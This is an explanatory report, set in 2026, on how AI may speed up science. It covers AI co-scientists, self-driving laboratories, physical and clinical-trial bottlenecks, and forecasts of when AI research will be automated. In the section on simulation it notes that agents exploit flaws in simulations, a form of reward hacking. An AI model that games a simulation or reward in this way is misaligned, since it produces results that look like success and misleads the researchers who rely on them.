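A drug's success in a dish is only weak evidence that it will help patients. Binimetinib, one of the three drugs that worked in the first test, stopped most of the leukaemia cells at very low doses. But in an earlier trial it did little for patients whose leukaemia had come back after heavy treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, and only another trial can show whether that would work.

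In these tests, Co-Scientist produced ideas and people did the experiments. Schmidgall and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, connected a later version to a partly automated reactor, which grows thin films from hot gases. The system worked out a safe recipe for an MXene, a layered material only a few atoms thick. The reactor then produced a layered material with important structural similarities to an MXene, though these don't confirm that it was one.

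AI agents have had the most freedom in physics. *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory in which agents acted as proposers, principal investigator, experimentalist and reviewers, and could reject one another's work. The agents chose a research question about calibrating the equipment, ran the experiment and assessed the results. People had built the apparatus and set the limits within which a safety agent could approve an experiment. Running an apparatus that takes all its instructions from a computer is computer-based work, and premise 4 holds for everything except building and repairing the apparatus.

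Biology has fewer such cases. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) describes both Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, as teams of agents that still work under expert oversight. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) says that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but that examples of the full cycle, from hypothesis to experiment to better hypothesis, are still often anecdotal.

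### How a self-driving laboratory works

In a self-driving laboratory, a program chooses each experiment, machines carry it out, and the result helps the program choose the next. Both the choice of experiments and the physical work must be automated. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a robot pipetting liquids from a fixed script doesn't adapt, and that a program choosing experiments for a person to carry out has no physical part.

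One laboratory of this kind, the Artificial Chemist, tunes quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on how one makes them. A typical search for a particular colour would go roughly like this:

1. People set the target colour and the permitted range of temperatures and flow rates.
2. The program tries a few settings and fits a statistical model to the results. For any new setting, the model gives a predicted score μ and an uncertainty σ.
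3. The program picks the next setting. A common rule is to choose the highest value of μ + κσ, where κ controls how adventurous the search is.
4. Pumps and heaters make the crystals, and an instrument measures their colour.
5. The program adds the result to the model and returns to step 3, until it reaches the target or runs out of materials.

Suppose one setting has a predicted score of 70 with an uncertainty of 2, and another has 64 with an uncertainty of 10. If κ is 1, the totals are 72 and 74, so the program tries the second setting, which has a lower predicted score but would provide more information.

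Automating experiments works well when they are short and similar, and an instrument can turn the result into a number. Self-driving laboratories have learned to grow carbon nanotubes at a chosen rate, and one used a powerful X-ray source to map the structures that a type of plastic can form, without anyone directly intervening. A hundred 15-minute experiments take about 25 hours when run one after another. If each experiment requires growing cells for three days, a hundred take 300 days. Running 20 at a time cuts that to 15 days, but the program can then learn from earlier results only four times instead of 99.

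Equipment faults are a harder problem, because the conditions in the apparatus may differ from those the program ordered. If a pump is partly blocked, the crystals come out the wrong colour and the model learns that a good recipe is bad. A technician might notice the pump making an odd noise, while a program can run a test to find the cause, but that uses time and material and sometimes changes the sample. Xu and colleagues warn that a laboratory can therefore become faster without its evidence getting any better. They also list delicate work by touch as an unsolved problem, which rules out automating many ordinary laboratory tasks, such as dissecting a mouse.

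Self-driving laboratories also rely on people to decide what is worth making. Most search for the best value within a range somebody chose, so they are better at improving a known type of material than at noticing that an unexpected by-product is more interesting.

### The argument from physical limits

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, argue that physical work limits research however capable AI becomes. They expect the cost of producing a hypothesis to approach zero, but the cost of testing one to barely fall without heavy investment in laboratories. A laboratory that can test ten ideas a week gains little from receiving a thousand instead of a hundred. Google and MIT reached a similar conclusion in a report covered in DeepTech's *MIT、谷歌发布重磅报告* (2026), whose headline calls experiments the new bottleneck.

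The limits vary from field to field. Particle physicists need machines like the Large Hadron Collider, which take years to build. Some materials researchers need rare metals that come from only a few countries. Medical researchers need volunteers, and many trials run late or stop early because researchers can't find enough.

This argument rules out instant science, but not necessarily much faster science. The limit is less serious if AI can reduce the number of physical steps or run more of them at once.

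**Better choice of experiments.** Choosing experiments well saves time even if none of them gets shorter. Suppose one in ten drugs that enter trials succeeds. If AI raised that to one in five, the same hospitals and patients would yield twice as many new drugs. This could be worth far more than the 16 per cent speed-up from instant discovery, and it needs no robots. But an AI system needs evidence to learn which drugs will work, and the cheap evidence comes mostly from cells and animals. Those results can differ greatly from what happens in patients, as they did for binimetinib. Rentosertib's Phase III results will be useful evidence here, although one drug can't establish a success rate.

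**Simulation.** A simulated experiment costs almost nothing, and an agent can write the simulation itself. Chemists already use simulations to study how a drug binds to a protein, and climate scientists depend on them. Tomašev and colleagues recommend using simulations to rule out bad ideas but not to replace experiments, because many are crude approximations. They add that agents are particularly good at exploiting a simulation's flaws. This is another case of reward hacking, and the error may be discovered only after an expensive experiment.

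Existing data can be misleading about cause and effect. Hospital records might show that patients on a certain drug live longer, but doctors may have given it mainly to healthier patients. An AI system can adjust for recorded differences, such as age, but not for unrecorded ones. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning the drug at random.

**Parallel trials.** Rentosertib's longest stage is enrolment, and more hospitals could shorten it. Each of the about 50 sites has to find one patient every four months. Doubling the number of sites would cut enrolment from 26 months to 13, if the new ones recruited equally well. AI could also help find suitable patients and keep them in the trial.

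Recruiting patients gets harder as the number of trials grows. Roughly 23,000 Americans develop the disease each year, or about 6.8 in every 100,000. A hundred trials the size of rentosertib's would need 32,000 patients. That is possible, since more than three million people worldwide have the disease, but many are too ill, live too far from a hospital or don't want to take part. Tomašev and colleagues add that AI could make the shortage worse by designing treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would leave each trial with fewer people to recruit from.

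**People working under AI direction.** The lack of robots is much less of an obstacle if technicians follow an AI system's instructions. Amodei's definition of powerful AI allows for this, and something close to it happened when laboratories tested Co-Scientist's ideas. A few excellent AI scientists could give thousands of technicians well-chosen work, which would transform research without fully automating it. The technicians would still work at human speed, and training more of them takes time.

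Robots could remove that limit for routine work. In one automated laboratory, they tested rentosertib's effects on ageing cells (*AI-Driven Robotics Laboratory Identifies Pharmacological TNIK Inhibition as a Potent Senomorphic Agent*). Physical work can also become much cheaper when engineers redesign the process, as with reading a human genome, the cost of which has fallen by several orders of magnitude. But robots can't make a mouse age faster or measure a drug's effects over a year in only a week.

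Together, these replies strongly counter the claim that laboratory work will keep research from speeding up. They are much weaker for human trials, where the slowest steps are recruiting volunteers and waiting for outcomes.

### Amodei's compressed century

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicted that once powerful AI exists, biology and medicine could progress as much in 5 to 10 years as they would have in 50 to 100 years with human researchers, roughly a tenfold acceleration. He calls this the "compressed 21st century".

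Amodei's main reason is that a small number of discoveries drive much of biology, especially new tools for measuring or changing living things. One example is CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known about the bacterial defence system behind it since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it this way. He thinks powerful AI would amount to having many more talented researchers, who could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

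He argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need large studies to detect any benefit. Covid vaccines, which worked very well, won approval in about nine months. He thinks that if drugs took around a year from start to finish, with many trials running at once, there would be time for several rounds of improvement within the decade.

Vaccines are a favourable example, though, because so many people were catching Covid that a trial could show within months whether vaccinated volunteers caught it less often. Pulmonary fibrosis develops over years, and some side effects appear just as slowly. A drug twice as good as rentosertib would need far fewer patients, but its developers would still want to know how those patients were doing a year later. If discovery were instant and nothing else changed, rentosertib would still take nine and a half years,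 so only one such project would fit in Amodei's decade, leaving no time to apply its lessons to another.

The history of drug development is another reason for doubt. Computers have helped chemists design drugs for decades, and machines can now test huge numbers of molecules automatically, but making the early stages cheaper has not been enough to lower the total cost. The inflation-adjusted cost of developing a new drug has roughly doubled every nine years, a pattern known as Eroom's law (Moore's law spelled backwards). Tomašev and colleagues cite an estimate of $2.6 billion per drug. Finding the candidate molecule for rentosertib cost less than a thousandth of that, although the larger figure includes failed projects and the cost of tying up money for years.

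Part of the reason is that each new drug has to improve on existing ones. AI could make this harder, because the more good drugs it helps to produce, the more the next one has to beat. The trend might still change, because powerful AI could also improve the choice of targets, the design of trials and the paperwork, whereas earlier tools were narrower. But if patients have to spend a year in a trial, these improvements wouldn't shorten that year.

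Amodei's estimate is therefore more plausible for laboratory biology than for approved medicines. A tool like CRISPR is useful as soon as other laboratories can repeat the method, which may take only weeks. If AI produced ten such tools in a year, biologists could start using all of them long before the first drug based on one reached a pharmacy.

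## Whether research or office work is automated first, and when

Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expect much of AI's benefit to come through faster research. Writing for Epoch AI in 2025, Erdil and Barnett argued that this is very likely wrong. They expected AI to take over most ordinary jobs before it could take over research, and the ordinary jobs to matter more to the economy even after AI could do research too.

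### What research is worth

Since 1988, US labour productivity has grown by about 1.9 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett attribute 0.2 percentage points of this to private research, using official statistics, and about as much to public research, so research explains about a fifth of the growth. Roughly half of the growth came from giving each worker more equipment, and much of the rest from better management, learning by doing and the spread of know-how.

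Erdil and Barnett also estimate that a 10 per cent increase in all labour would raise output by about 6 per cent, probably five times as much as the same increase in research. The US spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on research labour, so a company selling AI has a far larger potential market in ordinary work. A company that does research also captures only part of the benefit, because competitors learn from that research.

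By the same figures, making research ten times as productive would raise growth from 1.9 to 5.5 per cent a year. Erdil and Barnett accept that automating research alone could add a few percentage points to growth, but they think automating everything else would add more.

A fifth is probably too low, though. In standard growth models, better technology also attracts investment, since firms buy a lot of new equipment only because research has made it better. If labour earns 60 per cent of income, this investment eventually raises the 0.4 points of growth from better technology to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67 points, which is a third of the total. National income also leaves out much of the benefit of research, since a patient whose cancer is cured gains far more than the price of the drug.

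### Why AI companies might automate research first

Erdil and Barnett argue that research would be automated after most other work because research jobs are so varied. Researchers handle equipment, coordinate with colleagues and manage long projects, so a system that could replace them could already replace most other workers. On this view, people would live through several waves of job losses before science sped up much.

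AI research might be automated first even if it is no easier than other computer-based work, because AI companies have the most reason to automate it and the best means. They own the records of their own code and experiments, and their staff can tell good work from bad. They pay researchers so much that even an expensive AI system could be worth running. Mistakes also do less harm than in many jobs. A laboratory can try a hundred ideas and keep the one that works, whereas a payroll department has to pay people correctly every month. Each improvement in AI researchers also helps to build better ones.

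In a discussion summarised in *A distillation of Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan*, Cotra raised a related worry that companies might earn just enough from customers to keep going, and put off products such as a good personal assistant until automated research had made them easy to build. Narayanan said he would change his views substantially if AI systems inside these companies were leading teams, making purchasing decisions and moving large sums of money.

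Erdil and Barnett doubt that the gains would compound for long, because researchers also need computing power for experiments.

### The order so far

Events in 2026 fit neither view completely. AI proved famous conjectures in mathematics while white-collar employment had hardly changed, which is not the order Erdil and Barnett expected. But they said that reasoning was the part of research easiest to automate, and mathematics requires little else. Medicine, their main example, has sped up much less.

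AI research and office work differ most clearly in how much AI is used. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main cause by October. Most American firms, meanwhile, used AI lightly or not at all. The difference in capability looks much smaller. OpenAI's agents finished 35 per cent of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and the best system completed 41 per cent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. The two tests are too different for a close comparison, but neither kind of work is obviously much closer to being automated.

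Epoch AI has also tested agents on a broader set of its own work than the three tasks they failed in February. The set included graphic design and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65 per cent of the available marks on average, so a person would still have to finish much of the work.

It is too early to say which kind of automation will be worth more, because neither has had a large effect on national income yet.

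### Turning a trend into a date

Small changes to how a milestone is defined can move its forecast date by years. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that for someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, a different definition can easily double or triple the wait until their median date, the one they think is as likely to be too early as too late. By her definition, AI research is fully automated once the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25 per cent.

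The AI Futures Project, the group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, uses three milestones:

- **Automated Coder:** the leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher:** a company would rather have only AI researchers than the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI:** AI is better than top experts at virtually all tasks, and could automate all white-collar work.

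In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple way to forecast the first of these. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the gain from AI is uplift minus 1. They assume that this gain keeps doubling at a steady rate. If U is today's uplift, V is the uplift at the milestone and D is the doubling time in months, the wait is:

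D × log₂[(V − 1)/(U − 1)]

Kokotajlo's estimates were an uplift of 2 for programmers, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table changes one estimate at a time, using other figures that the three forecasters mention:

| Change to Kokotajlo's estimates | Months from August 2026 | Date |
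|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| The gain doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Uplift is already 4 | 13 | September 2027 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 | 33 | May 2029 |
| The milestone needs an uplift of 32 | 25 | September 2028 |

The forecast changes by only 20 months if programmers are 20 per cent faster rather than four times as fast, because exponential growth soon makes up for a low start. It depends much more on whether the growth continues.

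Forecasts based on METR's time horizon are less certain, because nobody knows how long a horizon the Automated Coder needs. Kokotajlo lowered his requirement from three years at 80 per cent reliability to one year after seeing Claude Opus 4.6, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Even one year may be too much. Cotra has pointed out that people divide long projects into shorter pieces, so agents that consistently finished 80-hour tasks might make progress on projects of any size, though she doubts this would work fully. Going from 80 hours to a working year of 2,000 hours takes 4.6 doublings, or about 17 months at the recent rate.

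### The forecast of November 2026

The AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply forward five days after METR published its assessment of Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) call the assessment their biggest single reason for the change.

They first work out how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. The company's index of model ability rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026). METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone makes progress 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, times as fast. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, put the chance of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4 per cent.

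They then use several methods to forecast the Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | What continues | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste improves at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Labour uplift | The uplift that staff report grows exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI does more of each research task, as in Anthropic's own figures | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per point of ability | Each extra point on the index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
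| Full model | Only simulations with a 1.7-fold acceleration count | February 2027 |

In the first method, the forecasters assume that research taste improves along with general ability. They estimate how good AI's taste is now, how much a year of progress improves it, and how much further it must improve to match the best researchers'. In the August update, they assumed that the best researchers' taste was worth about four times as much as a median researcher's. Progress has been faster than they expected, so closing the remaining gap takes less time, even if AI doesn't speed up research any further.

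This assumes that AI's research taste is equally good across different kinds of decisions, which the tests so far don't support. Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments better than human experts when each one gave quick feedback, but models have done poorly at deciding what to investigate. Extrapolating from tests of choosing experiments with quick feedback could therefore predict that AI will reach the top human level years before it does so at deciding what to investigate.

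The full model gives the earliest date because it also lets AI speed up its own improvement. Lifland and his co-authors run it many times with different assumptions and discard the runs that don't show a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs reached that level, so the February date comes from combinations of assumptions that he considered unlikely three months earlier. If they also require that AI's contribution was only 1.2-fold in May, the date is later.

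The methods mostly agree, but much of their evidence comes from one company. If Anthropic's index overstated the company's progress, or METR overestimated AI's abilities, several of the dates would be wrong for the same reason.

All the forecasters now think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028, because they expect automated researchers to produce it quickly. They therefore expect AI research to be automated first and office work to follow, perhaps within months. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though the forecasters think companies and governments should slow it.

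### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra had reached a similar conclusion a few days earlier. She thinks Anthropic's researchers may be getting about ten times as much done as they would without AI. She writes that if better AI keeps speeding up AI research, the "naive extrapolation" gives superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) within a year.

The effect of compounding depends on how much each step speeds up the next. Suppose a year's worth of progress at the old pace now takes six months, and each such step doubles the pace again. The next step takes three months and the one after that six weeks, and any number of further steps would fit into the first 12 months. If each step makes progress only 20 per cent faster, the second takes five months and the third a little over four, so the first 12 months bring little more than two years' worth of progress at the old pace.

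Cotra says her tenfold figure is very uncertain. She did not see the parts of METR's assessment that Anthropic removed, which included METR's reasons for giving AI most of the credit. Because ideas get harder to find, some of the future improvement in AI assistance will only maintain today's pace.

### Forecasts of slower change

In their 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil estimated that AI would become able to do everything people do remotely in around 2045, and Besiroglu expected this about five years sooner. Erdil said forecasters have no trend they can simply extend to find a date for full automation. Extrapolating from AI's tiny share of the economy at the time would put it centuries away, which he didn't believe.

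Besiroglu said this forecast would change if, for example, an AI system finished an unfamiliar new video game or OpenAI earned something like $500 billion a year. Revenue of $100 billion would not have been a big surprise. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached that annual rate by July 2026, so revenue alone doesn't yet give Besiroglu much reason to change the forecast.

Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, estimates when AI research will be automated. The model relates automation to effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If f is the share of research tasks that AI can automate, f/(1 − f) grows 2.7-fold each time effective compute grows by a certain factor, which is about 17 in the middle of Kwa's range.

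Going from half of all tasks to 99 per cent means raising the ratio of automated to unautomated tasks from 1 to 99. This takes 4.6 such steps, or roughly a 490,000-fold increase in effective compute. Kwa assumes that algorithms become five times as efficient each year and that computing power grows 2.6-fold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year. At that rate the increase takes just over five years. If AI could automate half of the tasks at the start of 2026, it would reach 99 per cent in 2031. If it could automate only a quarter, it would reach 99 per cent in 2032. Kwa's full simulation, which includes AI speeding up research and slower growth in computing power after 2029, also has a median of 2032.

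Kwa deliberately made the model conservative by assuming that AI never automates every task and that superhuman taste gives no boost. Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or people slow it down.

DeepMind co-founders Legg and Hassabis give earlier dates, but for different milestones. In November 2026 Legg put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*. Minimal AGI could arrive well before AI that can replace a good lawyer. Hassabis expects AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's October article *'It's Soon'*.

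The most detailed reply to the November forecast is Karthik Tadepalli's *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026). Tadepalli, who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that METR's evidence concerns only the automation of AI research. Many people who expect slow change think it will be hard to go from automating AI research to automating everything else, because developers will need data from other fields. METR's assessment gives them no reason to change their minds. This step is also the weakest part of the forecast for office work, since a superhuman AI researcher would still have to find out how a particular hospital runs its billing department.

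Tadepalli also thinks AI may account for less of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive should give them more chips to experiment with. Tadepalli uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt in which doubling the growth of experimental computing power would by itself speed up progress 1.24-fold.

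In the same model, making every researcher seven times as fast is worth about as much as having 50 times as many researchers. If AI sped up Anthropic's researchers that much, the company should prefer losing 98 per cent of them to losing AI. Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree. When OpenAI asked its own researchers what they would give up to keep the newest AI, the median answer was 40 per cent of their team, or 30 per cent of its computing power. That implies the newest AI makes them only about 1.3 times as fast. But the question compared it with GPT-5.2, a model from late 2025, rather than with no AI, so the estimate leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided.

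Other forecasts fall in between. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development. Patel, who is usually more cautious about AI than his guests from AI labs, now expects superintelligence by 2030.

Narayanan gives no date. In July he still thought people should treat AI like earlier technologies, whose effects took time to spread, unless something such as recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. The economists Moll and Imas consider growth above 10 per cent a year extremely unlikely for the next 10 to 15 years, even though they accept that AI's capabilities are exploding. They could therefore be right about growth even if the November forecast is right about AI research.

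### How often the forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project publishes its revisions, so outsiders can follow them. When the group released "AI 2027" in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. It then moved later, and in 2026 it came back:

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
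|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| Around the end of 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |

The change in the last row is bigger than it looks, because the Superhuman AI Researcher is a harder milestone than the Automated Coder. In August, Lifland gave a 50 per cent chance that the Automated Coder would not arrive before January 2030, and a 10 per cent chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. Three months later, he expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027.

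Greenblatt has changed direction too. He moved his AGI forecast later in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) because progress that year had not been unusually fast. By spring 2026 he had moved it earlier, as he explained in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, partly because he expected companies to train models with much more computing power in 2026.

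Forecasters were right to change their dates in response to METR's assessment, which was important. But the dates moved by two or three years within a few months, so they are not reliable to the nearest year. The measures also disagree with one another. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that AI was progressing at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75 per cent. By November, the 1.7-fold acceleration was five months ahead of the same scenario.

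The largest forecasting errors have mostly been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. AI researchers expected slower progress than occurred, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, expected even slower progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, in about 2054. Todd points out that AI solved one of the seven, a question on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in September 2026, about 28 years earlier.

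An older forecast by Cotra, based on the computing power that advanced AI would need, was too slow because it underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. According to a review quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, she predicted spending and chip prices well, but algorithms improved by 200 per cent a year instead of the 30 per cent she had assumed. Over five years, those rates produce a 243-fold improvement instead of a 3.7-fold one.

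Most forecasters were more accurate about the economy. They expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and there has been none. Their record therefore gives more reason to expect capable systems early than to expect office jobs to disappear early.

Company leaders were the main group to be too optimistic about capability, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took six to 18 months. Applying this rule to Suleyman's forecast that AI would fully automate most professional tasks within 12 to 18 months gives a date between February 2027 and August 2030.
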